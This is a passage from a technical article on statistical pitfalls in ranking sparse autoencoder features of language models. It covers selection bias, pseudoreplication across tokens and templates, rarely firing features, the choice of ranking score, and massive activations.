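Low power can also make a widespread effect look localised. In another of Yarkoni's examples, a trait correlates at 0.3 with activity in half the brain. A study of 20 people would probably detect only a few small areas, with correlations around 0.75 to 0.80, and the researcher might conclude that the relationship is strong and confined to those areas. A short list of top SAE features could give the same false impression of a behaviour that depends weakly on many features.

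Yarkoni's explanation is compatible with that of Vul and colleagues, because inflation requires both noise and selection. In the example with ten regions, the researcher still selects by focusing on the regions that pass. Reporting all ten would remove the bias in their average, and recruiting more participants would reduce the bias in those that pass. Similarly, when a researcher remeasures selected SAE features on held-out data, meaning prompts that played no part in the selection, the new estimates are unbiased only if the researcher reports every selected feature, including those whose difference disappears.

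### What five of the participants agreed on

In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010), five researchers who had contributed to the debate (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Nichols, Poldrack and Vul) tried to establish how much common ground there was. Each answered 14 questions in 100 words or less, and then they agreed on a joint answer to each question.

They agreed that circular analysis was a problem in neuroscience, that slight distortions were common and severe ones less so, and that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size. They considered it never acceptable to draw statistical conclusions from a circular analysis. They still wanted researchers to keep exploring their data, as long as they present the results as exploratory. They accepted data from new participants as independent or, for conclusions about the same participants, data from separate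 scanning runs.

Nichols thought that circularity caused few false positives and that uncorrected thresholds were still a more common cause. Such thresholds had produced apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Yarkoni (2010), in *fourteen questions about selection bias circularity nonindependence etc*, agreed and considered the word "circular" somewhat misleading. Yarkoni wrote that in most cases the second analysis depends partly on the first but still adds some information.

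The five disagreed about whether a paper may print a circular effect size. Kriegeskorte and Vul said no. Nichols would allow it if the paper labelled the number as circular and had detected the effect with a valid test. Lindquist saw no inherent problem when a study aims to detect an effect rather than measure it, provided that the paper explains how to interpret the number. Poldrack generally wanted an independent estimate alongside the circular one, but would accept a clear warning instead. All five agreed that a paper that prints such a number must say that it is circular.

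Nichols and Kriegeskorte also disagreed about graphs of the selected data. Nichols considered the graphs essential for checking that outliers had not produced the result. Kriegeskorte objected that such a graph mixes real results with an illustration of the hypothesis, and that readers would take it as evidence.

These answers reflected different views of what brain-imaging studies should achieve. Nichols argued that research budgets are too limited to require one experiment to locate an effect and another to measure it. Vul thought that most brain regions respond at least slightly to most contrasts, so researchers learn little from detecting a response unless they also know its size. Vul and colleagues had made the same point about correlations in the earlier paper. A correlation of 0.96 would mean that brain activity accounts for 92% of the variation in a trait, while a correlation of 0.1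 would mean that it accounts for 1%.

The argument about cost is usually weaker for language models, because running new prompts is much cheaper than scanning more people. Vul's argument probably applies to many SAE features. Prompts that elicit a behaviour often also differ in topic, length or style from prompts that don't, so a large enough sample will reveal some difference in many features.

### Does double dipping increase false positives?

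Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, argues that double dipping does not raise the rate of false positives, which statisticians also call Type I errors. Rubin calculates this rate as

1 − (1 − α)^k

where α is the significance threshold and k is the number of tests that the researcher uses to reach a stated conclusion. Suppose a researcher looks at 100 correlations, tests the largest and draws a conclusion about that one alone. According to Rubin, k is then 1 and the rate remains 5%, because the conclusion does not concern the other 99. Rubin makes a similar argument about repeated testing with a 20-sided die: the chance of an eight on the twentieth throw is 5%, regardless of the throws before it.

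Rubin requires the second result in double dipping to be independent of the first. If a researcher uses the same result both to suggest a hypothesis and to support it, Rubin considers this an error of theoretical reasoning that doesn't change the false-positive rate.

The simulated brain region tests this argument directly. In each run, Kriegeskorte and colleagues tested one hypothesis about one region, so k was 1 and the formula gives a rate of 5%. The observed rate was 20%, and allowing for the limited number of runs, the true rate was probably between 13% and 29%. In a circular analysis, the second result is by definition not independent of the selection. If Rubin excluded the simulation for that reason, the defence would cover only analyses that Kriegeskorte and colleagues also consider valid.

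The disagreement is about which hypothetical repetitions of a study should count. Rubin imagines a researcher who tests the same feature every time. If that feature has no true difference, it will pass in 5% of the repetitions. But a researcher who ranks 32,768 features and tests the top one will usually test a different feature each time. If none has a true difference, the top feature will still pass almost every time, since its observed difference will average about 4.1 standard errors. This second rate is the relevant one for someone reading about a top-ranked feature. Rubin's 5% applies if the researcher tests the chosen feature on held-out prompts, because the choice can no longer depend on the noise in the test data.

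Rubin also warns about differences that are real but theoretically trivial, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called "crud". Testing on held-out data does not filter these out. For example, a feature that responds to prompt length may differ between two conditions in every new sample, even if it is unrelated to the behaviour under study.

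## Deciding what counts as one independent observation

The standard errors in the running example assume that the 400 prompts are independent, meaning that the noise in one doesn't predict the noise in another. Researchers often have many more measurements than independent observations. A prompt of 100 tokens yields 100 activations for each feature, a template can produce dozens of prompts, and a model can answer the same question many times. Measurements from the same source tend to have correlated noise, so treating them as independent makes the standard error too small, which enlarges t-statistics and shrinks p-values.

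### Two rats, twenty measurements

Hurlbert named this error pseudoreplication in 1984, after finding it in almost half of the ecological studies that used statistical tests. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates it with two simulated rats, each measured ten times, from a population with a mean of 50. A test that treats all 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027 and a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true mean. Averaging each rat's measurements first leaves two values, and the test then gives a p-value of 0.287 and an interval from −46 to 119. The researcher could learn more about these two rats by measuring them again, but not about the population.

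Lazic looked for the error in the August 2008 issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. Seventeen papers used statistical tests, but only three gave enough detail for a reader to check, and two of those three appeared to contain the error. Lazic suspected it in five of the other 14. The abstract reports these results as 12% and "a further 36%", but the percentages can't be added because the first is out of 17 papers and the second is out of 14. Lazic picked the issue because it illustrated the problem well, so neither figure is an estimate of how common the error is in neuroscience.

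Fiorillo had recorded from dozens of neurons in two monkeys. In a reply to Lazic, Fiorillo argued that the study was about neurons rather than differences between animals, and that it is rational to treat neurons as independent if the researcher doesn't know how their responses are related. The first argument works for conclusions about those two monkeys. The second does not prevent false positives, because their rate depends on the actual correlation between neurons' responses, whether or not the researcher knows it.

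### Tokens from the same prompt

*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the standard SAE training objective implicitly assumes features are independent across tokens. Real text violates this assumption. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that after a feature activates, the model's activations on later tokens stay aligned with that feature's direction. The alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents, and how long it lasted varied widely between features. They measured the model's activations rather than the SAE features' activations. The latter are mostly zero and may be less strongly correlated.

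Let ρ be the correlation between a feature's activations on two tokens of the same prompt, σ² the variance of a single activation, and m the number of tokens per prompt. The variance of a prompt's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the prompt's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect. It equals 1 if the tokens are independent and m if they are perfectly correlated. For 200 prompts of 100 tokens with a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The 20,000 tokens therefore carry about as much information about the mean as 960 independent tokens (20,000/20.8). The correct standard error is about 4.6 times (√20.8) the one that assumes independence.

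With 200 such prompts in each condition, a feature with no true difference would pass the usual 5% threshold whenever its observed difference exceeded 0.43 times the correct standard error, which happens 67% of the time. If all 32,768 features had this correlation, the expected number of false positives would rise from about 1,640 to about 21,900.

Making the prompts longer adds little information. At 1,000 tokens each, the 200 prompts would provide as much information as 996 independent tokens, and no prompt length could raise that number above 1,000. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the information.

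Treating tokens as independent also distorts the ranking. A feature for a particular punctuation mark might have a correlation of 0.01, while one for a document's topic might have 0.2. If no feature truly differed, t-statistics would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 for features like the punctuation one and about 4.6 for features like the topic one. The top of the list would therefore consist mostly of features that stay active over long stretches of text.

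Averaging over each prompt first, as in the running example, solves the problem without an estimate of ρ, because the spread of the 200 averages already reflects it. Lazic points out two drawbacks. An average over ten tokens counts as much as a more precise one over 500, and averaging can introduce bias if the number of observations is related to the outcome. Mixed models, which estimate the variation between and within prompts together, retain the information about precision. Fitting one to each of 32,768 mostly inactive features would be considerably harder than averaging.

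### Templates, paraphrases and repeated answers

Averaging over tokens does not remove the dependence between related prompts. Suppose the 200 prompts in each condition come from ten templates, with 20 prompts per template, and the averages of prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 200 prompts give about as much information as 42 independent ones. The standard error of the difference grows from 0.1s to 0.22s, and the largest difference expected by chance among 32,768 features grows from 0.41s to about 0.91s.

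The worst design uses one template for all the prompts with the behaviour and another for all the prompts without it. Lazic cites a calculation in which two groups of ten observations, with a correlation of 0.30 within each group, give a false positive rate of 37% instead of 5%. With 200 prompts per group, a correlation of only 0.05 would raise the rate to 56%. No later analysis can separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the template. If every template appears in both conditions, whatever a template adds equally to both cancels out when one condition is subtracted from the other.

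Answers to the same question are also related. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster, which reduces one set of 670 graded answers to 52 clusters. If the answers within a cluster were perfectly correlated, treating all 670 as independent would make the standard error about 3.6 times too small. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disclose mental health problems, averages over all the prompts about each of 42 symptoms, including five rephrasings of each questionnaire item. The standard error of these averages reflects the actual correlation within a group, because the averages vary less when the correlation is low. The method therefore does not assume perfect correlation, contrary to the researchers' reason for calling it conservative.

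*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors. These start from the usual variance and add the product of the deviations for every pair of results in the same cluster. If results within a cluster tend to deviate in the same direction, the standard error grows. If their deviations are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error barely changes. The library *evalci* (2026) instead uses a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Permutation tests should likewise shuffle the labels of whole prompts rather than tokens. None of these methods makes up for having few clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that confidence intervals based on clustered standard errors can fail in small samples, so they may be unreliable with only ten templates.

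Parts of a model can also be pseudoreplicates. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Heads in the same layer share inputs, so the paper's main test shuffles group labels only within each layer. Selected features also have correlated noise, which weakens a test that treats 200 of them as 200 independent observations.

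### What new data can support

In the 2010 discussion of brain imaging, Kriegeskorte and colleagues accepted new scanning runs of the same people only for conclusions about those people. Kriegeskorte distinguished the noise in measuring one person, which differs between runs, from the variation between people, which can be sampled again only with new participants. Two datasets should not be completely independent, because then no true effect could appear in both. Nichols warned that splitting each person's data does not create two independent datasets for conclusions about people in general, since both halves share that person's lasting characteristics.

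According to Vul, whether a test needs new participants depends on how the claim identifies the brain region. A claim that a particular location in a standard brain atlas responds to reward must be tested on new participants. If the researcher has located a face-selective region separately in each person, new data from the same people can show whether those regions respond more to faces than to bodies.

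An SAE feature is like a brain region located in one person, because its index has no meaning in another model. New prompts can test a claim about that feature, but testing a claim about language models in general requires other models. A claim of intermediate scope can extend only as far as the researcher has drawn new samples.

| New sample | What stays the same | What a repeated difference supports |
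|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Prompts | The difference extends through these prompts |
| Answers | Questions | It does not depend on which answers the model happened to give |
| Prompts | Templates | It holds for these templates |
| Templates | Data source | It holds for this source's way of eliciting the behaviour |
| Data sources | Model and SAE | It accompanies the behaviour in different kinds of text |
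| Models | Method of analysis | Other models show a similar difference |

Comparing two versions of a model requires particular care. Lazic describes an experiment with one treated rat, one untreated rat and 100 cells from each. Any two rats differ somewhat, so measuring enough cells will produce a significant result even if the treatment does nothing. The same problem arises when we compare one model fine-tuned on harmful advice with one fine-tuned on sound advice. With more prompts, we can measure the difference between these two models more precisely, but we need several training runs in each condition to attribute it to the harmful advice.

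### Leaving out a kind of transformation

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested selected features at two of these levels. They asked which features change when a request stays the same but its context, format or wording varies. They used 27 SAEs from eight language models and altered 1,000 prompts in six ways, such as adding irrelevant context. Each alteration had five variants, called operators, and each operator produced up to three texts. For every prompt and alteration, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features with large changes that went in the same direction for at least four of the five operators.

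Mei and Ma first selected features using one text per operator and tested them on the remaining texts. The features changed in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features chosen at random from the same candidates. They then left one operator out of the selection and tested the features on it. The rate was 89% when they selected features that changed consistently under all four remaining operators, and 85% when they required only three. The drop suggests that some changes were specific to the operators used for selection, though most carried over to the one left out.

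Even the second test covers only new operators for the same alteration and the same prompt. The features selected for two different alterations had an average overlap of 0.35, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 with that overlap would share about ten features.

The unit of observation also affected which features were selected. Mei and Ma normally averaged the texts from each operator before checking for consistency, which gave five observations. When they treated all 15 texts as separate observations, the overlap with the original selection was only 0.70.

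### When the feature itself does not recur

Held-out prompts cannot show whether a feature depends on the SAE's training run, because they all pass through the same SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity within pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

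In an SAE with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared with another SAE. For a smaller model and an SAE with 32,768 features, 42% were shared, and about 35% appeared in only one of nine SAEs. Many unshared features had good explanations. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated.

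Other studies find more agreement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. That average can include many poor matches. For example, it would be the same if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The smaller dictionary probably explains part of the difference from Llama, because Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

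A statement such as "feature 12,345 responds to flattery" therefore describes one dictionary. If the features on a list of 200 recurred at the 30% rate, only about 60 would have a counterpart after retraining. The activations of the other 140 may still really differ between the conditions, so those features are not necessarily false positives. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even the unstable features of different SAEs occupy largely the same subspace, a limited set of directions within the model's activations. Different seeds often divide that subspace into different features. A claim about a group of related directions may therefore hold after retraining even when a claim about one of them does not. To test this, a researcher can repeat the whole selection with a second SAE and compare the selected features by direction, since feature numbers are arbitrary.

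Retraining takes a lot of compute, but properties of a single SAE can help predict which features will recur. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on a small model, using three seeds. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features recurred in both of the other SAEs, but with 256 only 3% did. In the 64-feature SAEs, a prediction from six measurements ranked a randomly chosen stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing rate alone. The best single predictor, at 82%, was the average similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be the most stable.

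## Choosing a score when features fire rarely and unevenly

With prompts as the unit of observation, the running example has 200 values per feature in each condition. For many features, nearly all of these values are zero because the feature does not fire, meaning its activation does not rise above zero, on any token of the prompt. Firing rates also vary widely between features, so there is far more evidence about some features than others. A feature's value can also be zero on most prompts and very large on a few, so one prompt may determine its average.

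### How firing rates differ between features

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, counted how often each SAE feature fired over 15 million tokens. The firing rates were approximately log-normal. The average squared activation was more unequal across features, and its logarithm looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

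Other researchers sort the features from most to least active and fit a power law, in which the firing rate is proportional to the rank raised to a negative exponent. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) found an exponent of about −1 for GPT-2, with the rate roughly proportional to 1/(rank + 6.8). *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) measured exponents between −1.00 and −1.20 for three SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found shallower slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 for two SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. Between rank 100 and rank 10,000, the firing rate falls about 250-fold with the steepest of these exponents and 14-fold with the shallowest.

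The power law holds only in the middle of the ranking. Ayonrinde's curve fits ranks 100 to 20,000 closely (R² = 0.996), but features beyond rank 20,000 fire less often than it predicts. Peter and Søgaard also saw a sharp drop among the least active features. A log-normal distribution would produce this shape, since on logarithmic axes its ranked values look nearly straight in the middle and bend down at the end. Peter and Søgaard's drop may also be partly due to their sample size, because a feature that fires once per million tokens will usually not appear in a sample of 100,000.

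At the other extreme, some features fire very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. The two densest features that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 track position in the text and fire on about 40% and 35% of tokens. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), typically 0.02% to 0.04% of an SAE's features fire more than 90% of the time, but 10.18% did in one SAE for a Pythia model.

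Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) explain in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* how some features come to fire always or never. In some models, a few activation dimensions have large values that barely change from token to token. Before training, a feature that points along this constant offset fires on every input, and one that points the opposite way never fires. With identical settings, almost no features were inactive for GPT-2, but 72% were for the protein model AlphaFold3. Subtracting the average activation before training removes this offset.

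These rates are per token, but the comparison is between prompts. Suppose the 32,768-feature SAE in the running example has 64 active features per token, firing rates follow Ayonrinde's formula, and each prompt has 100 tokens. The feature at rank 10,000 then fires on about one token in 1,300, or about 30 times in the 400 prompts. But firings tend to cluster. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) describes a feature that fired at more than 50 positions in one text and at none in another. If the 30 firings came in groups of five, only six prompts would contain any. More than two thirds of the SAE's features would fire even less often.

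### What a handful of active prompts can show

Take a feature that is active on 4 of the 400 prompts and has no true difference. Any four prompts are equally likely to be the active ones, so the probability that all four show the behaviour is

(200 × 199 × 198 × 197) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.062

If 10,000 features fired this rarely, about 620 of them would be active only on prompts with the behaviour, and another 620 only on prompts without it. The first group would look perfectly selective.

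A permutation test accounts for this. It repeatedly reassigns the labels "with" and "without" among the prompts, and its p-value is the share of reassignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. For a feature active on k prompts, the most extreme result is that all k show the behaviour. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore the number of ways to choose k prompts from the 200 with the behaviour, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all 400. For k = 4 this is 0.062, so a feature active on only four prompts cannot reach even the usual 5% level.

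The Bonferroni correction keeps the familywise error rate at 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. With 32,768 features, the threshold is about 0.0000015. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0000026 for a feature that fires on 18 prompts and 0.0000012 for one that fires on 19. A feature must therefore fire on at least 19 prompts to pass, even if it never fires without the behaviour. A two-sided test raises this minimum to 20, and a dictionary of 2.1 million features raises the one-sided minimum to 25. A feature needs about 55 active prompts if only four fifths of them show the behaviour.

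Collecting more prompts allows more features to reach the minimum but does not lower it. A feature active on 1% of prompts would need about 2,000 prompts in total instead of 400.

### How one large activation can decide a mean

A t-test compares the t-statistic with a bell-shaped curve. With 200 values per condition, this is usually a good approximation, but it fails when nearly all the values are zero. Suppose a feature has the same activation on each of its four active prompts, and all four show the behaviour. The t-statistic is 2.0 and the two-sided p-value is 0.045, while the permutation test gives 0.12. Among features with four equal activations and no true difference, a t-test at the 5% level will flag 12%. For otherwise similar features, it will flag none of those with three active prompts, 6% of those with five and 3% of those with six.

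Unequal activations cause a different problem. If a feature is active on only one prompt, with activation x, the difference in means is x/200 and the estimated standard error is also x/200. The t-statistic is therefore exactly 1, however large x is, while the raw difference grows in proportion to x.

A single large activation can also hide a difference that appears across many other prompts. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on 40 of 200 prompts with the behaviour and on 10 of 200 without it, and 0 on the rest. The difference in means is 0.15 and the t-statistic is 4.6. If one of the 40 activations were 100 instead of 1, the difference would rise to 0.65 and the t-statistic would fall to 1.3. That one prompt would move the feature up a ranking by raw difference but make it fail a t-test.

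Across thousands of features, heavy-tailed noise produces much larger extremes than normal noise. Suppose the probability that the noise exceeds x is x^(−α) for every x above 1. Among m features, the expected number above x is m·x^(−α), which equals one when

x = m^(1/α)

For α = 3 and 32,768 features, this is 32, compared with an expected maximum of 4.1 for normal noise. The standard deviation of this power-law noise is 0.87, so 32 lies about 35 standard deviations above its mean. With 2.1 million features the value quadruples to 128, while the normal maximum rises only to 5.0. We use an exponent of 3 only for illustration. The exponents measured earlier describe differences between features, and a single feature's activations may have lighter or heavier tails.

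Averaging over prompts reduces the extremes but does not eliminate them. If each of the 200 values in a condition has this power-law distribution, their mean is close to normal except in the far tail, where one prompt's value accounts for most of the deviation. The probability that at least one of the 200 values exceeds a large number s is about 200/s³. Among 32,768 features, we can expect about one to contain a value above 187, which adds roughly 0.94 to its mean, or about 11 standard errors of the difference between conditions. Measured in standard errors, this extreme is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes 64 times as many prompts. Averaging helps even less when a feature fires rarely, because most of the values in the average are zeros.

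Tests on artificial data may miss this problem. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 known features, whose assumed firing rates range from 40% down to 0.05%. When a feature fires, its strength is drawn from a normal distribution cut off at zero, so a ranking score could perform well on these data and still be vulnerable to very large activations in a real model.

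### What each score pushes to the top

A feature's mean activation is its firing rate multiplied by its average activation when active. Scores differ mainly in how much weight they give to each part and in how they treat noise. Besides the raw mean difference and Cohen's d, researchers use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random prompt with the behaviour has a higher activation than a random prompt without it, counting ties as one half. The AUC is 0.5 if the feature does not separate the conditions. Two other scores, the ratio of firing rates and the difference between them, ignore how strongly a feature fires.

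The table compares these scores for four invented features in the running example, with 200 prompts per condition.

| Feature | Mean difference | Cohen's d | AUC | Ratio of firing rates | Difference in firing rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active at 1 on 4 prompts with the behaviour and none without | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.51 | Infinite | 2 points |
| Active at 100 on one prompt with the behaviour and none without | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Infinite | 0.5 points |
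| Active on every prompt, averaging 1.05 with the behaviour and 1.00 without (standard deviation 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 points |
| Active at 1 on 80 prompts with the behaviour and 40 without | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 2 | 20 points |

The raw difference ranks the feature with one huge activation first. Cohen's d and AUC give their highest scores to the feature that is always active and shifts slightly but consistently. The ratio of firing rates is highest for the two rarest features, although four active prompts are weak evidence and one is practically none. Adding 1 to every count avoids infinite ratios, but the feature with four active prompts would still score 5, compared with about 2 for the feature with 120.

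Ranking by the difference in firing rates puts the last feature first, which is reasonable here because that feature has a sizeable difference and fires on many prompts. But this score is also biased towards features that fire on about half of the prompts, because their measured rates vary most by chance. With 200 prompts per condition, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points for a firing rate of 50%, and 1 point for a rate of 1%.

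Selecting features by AUC excludes rare ones almost completely. A feature that fires only on inputs with the behaviour has an AUC of 0.5 plus half its firing rate on those inputs, and firing on other inputs can only lower its AUC. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) required an AUC of at least 0.6, which rules out any feature active on fewer than 20% of inputs with the behaviour, however selective it is. The study also required a Cohen's d of at least 0.3 and a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01 in a rank test. Its main analysis ranked features by Cohen's d, and it repeated the analysis with AUC and with a frequency ratio.

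The features chosen by AUC had an average Cohen's d similar to that of the features chosen by d, which the paper interprets as strong agreement between the two scores. Some agreement was inevitable, because both lists contained only features that had passed the same thresholds on both scores. The study's main conclusion did not depend on the choice of score. It examined five features from the AUC ranking in detail and classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature.

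Even a better score for activation differences does not measure a feature's influence on the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared several scores on four models and eleven tasks. For each task, the paper used each score to choose up to ten features, then set their activations to zero on held-out prompts. In every combination of model and task, features chosen by a gradient-based estimate of their effect changed the output more when zeroed than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients. In most combinations, they also changed it more than features chosen by mean difference.

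Rare firing helps explain why activation averages predict these effects poorly. The effect of ablating a feature depends on whether it fires where the model's output is sensitive to it. Guo and colleagues approximate the average effect as the sum of two terms. One depends on the feature's average activation, and the other on how its activation and the model's sensitivity vary together. If the feature fires rarely, the second term can be larger than the first and can have the opposite sign.

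### Filters, binarizing, ranks and trimming

A minimum firing count removes features with too few active prompts for a reliable comparison. The researcher should count active prompts in both conditions together, because the total does not depend on which prompts have the behaviour. Requiring a minimum only among prompts with the behaviour would favour features that fired more on those prompts by chance. In the running example, 19 would be a natural minimum, since features with fewer active prompts cannot pass the Bonferroni threshold. Removing features also loosens the threshold for the rest, but only slightly. With 8,000 candidates instead of 32,768, a feature would still need 17 active prompts.

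Excluding features that fire rarely removes many specific features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) kept a feature only if at least 15 text samples activated it among 2 million tokens, and if it still fired on at least 90% of those samples after they were shortened. Together, these filters removed 51% of the features from SAEs with about 65,000 features and 79% from those with about a million. The paper acknowledges that the filters may favour simpler features. Researchers studying a rare behaviour could easily lose the features they are looking for, and would do better to collect prompts on which such features fire more often.

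Binarizing replaces each activation with 1 if the feature fired and 0 if not. This prevents a large activation from dominating, but discards every difference in strength, including the one for the always-active feature in the table. It also gives weak activations the same weight as strong ones, even though they can mean different things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) shows a feature whose strong activations are mostly on apostrophes, while its weaker ones include other punctuation. Gao and colleagues found that a feature for repetitive text had clear top activations, but that a random sample of its activations usually looked unrelated to repetition. A threshold above zero, set without looking at the conditions, would exclude many of these weak activations.

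Prompt length can also distort binarized scores. If a feature fires independently on one token in 1,000, it will be active on about 5% of 50-token prompts and 10% of 100-token prompts. So if the prompts with the behaviour are twice as long as those without it, the feature will be active on nearly twice the share of them, even if it is unrelated to the behaviour.

Replacing activations with ranks limits the influence of large values while keeping some information about strength. In the earlier example with 40 and 10 active prompts, changing one activation from 1 to 100 leaves the AUC at 0.575. The Mann–Whitney test, which is based on the same quantity as AUC, is therefore much less sensitive to outliers than a t-test. But for a rare feature almost all activations are tied at zero, so the test effectively compares firing rates. The test's standard error must also be corrected for ties. With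 396 zeros among 400 prompts, the uncorrected value is 5.8 times too large. Even with the correction, the normal approximation gives p = 0.045 when all four active prompts are in the same group, the same misleading value as the t-test. A permutation test on the ranks avoids this error.

Trimming, which discards the most extreme values before averaging, works poorly when most values are zero. Trimming the top 5% of each condition removes ten prompts, so a feature active on ten or fewer prompts in each condition would have a mean of zero in both. This would erase a difference supported by ten prompts along with any outliers. Capping large values instead of deleting them keeps every active prompt, but the cap determines how much difference in activation strength remains.

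Researchers can avoid having to choose one compromise by reporting the two parts of the mean separately. Let p₁ and p₀ be the firing rates with and without the behaviour, and a₁ and a₀ the average activations on active prompts. Then

difference in means = (p₁ − p₀)(a₁ + a₀)/2 + (a₁ − a₀)(p₁ + p₀)/2

The first term comes from firing more often and the second from firing more strongly. One huge activation inflates both terms, because a₁ appears in each. In the example with 40 and 10 active prompts, the outlier raises the first term from 0.15 to 0.34 and the second from zero to 0.31. When the second term is large, the researcher should check whether a few prompts are responsible. The decomposition requires at least one active prompt in each condition, and estimates of a₁ and a₀ are unreliable when only a few prompts are active.

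### Massive activations at the top of importance rankings

Very large activations can also distort a ranking because of how an SAE represents them. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extreme values in a few dimensions of the activation vector and on a few tokens, often including the first. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that, in ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

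Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs per model with different random seeds. They ranked features by importance, measured by how much ablating each feature increased the model's prediction error. They counted features from two seeds as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In seven of the ten models, the top-ranked features were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole.

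An SAE that keeps a fixed number of active features can reconstruct the dominant direction with one feature aligned with it, or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel. Different seeds lead to different combinations. Ablating one feature in such a group breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the feature appears important. To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from ablation.

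A simple remedy is to exclude the affected features from the ranking. Delisle and Tan removed every feature whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction was at least 0.01, which was between 0.7% and 3.9% of the active features. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred across seeds. In Pythia-1.4B, using features from the new ranking to edit the model's choice between "is" and "are" also raised the success rate from 0% to 32%. The improvement was smaller in GPT-2 (9%) and Qwen-2.5-7B (4%). Retraining the SAE without the dominant direction gave similar reproducibility. Subtracting the average activation, which is Simon and colleagues' remedy for constant offsets, is not enough here, because Delisle and Tan had already done so before training.

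The severity depends on the model and the SAE. The problem did not appear in Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B, or in SAEs of the older design, which penalizes the sum of the activations.

Delisle and Tan ranked features by the effect of ablation, so their results do not measure how often the same features top a ranking by activation difference. But the mechanism could affect such rankings too. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least partly aligned with the dominant direction. If one condition's text has a larger share of these tokens, the features' average activations will differ between conditions.

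Prompt length alone could have this effect. In GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found a feature that activates at about 14.7 on the first token and much more weakly elsewhere. If we ignore the smaller values, its average over tokens is 0.29 for a 50-token prompt and 0.15 for a 100-token prompt. If prompts with the behaviour are consistently shorter than those without it, this feature will show a difference even on held-out data.

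Excluding the first token from the average works better in some models than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remains at 99.7%. Checking how closely the top features align with the dominant direction is therefore safer than relying on token position.

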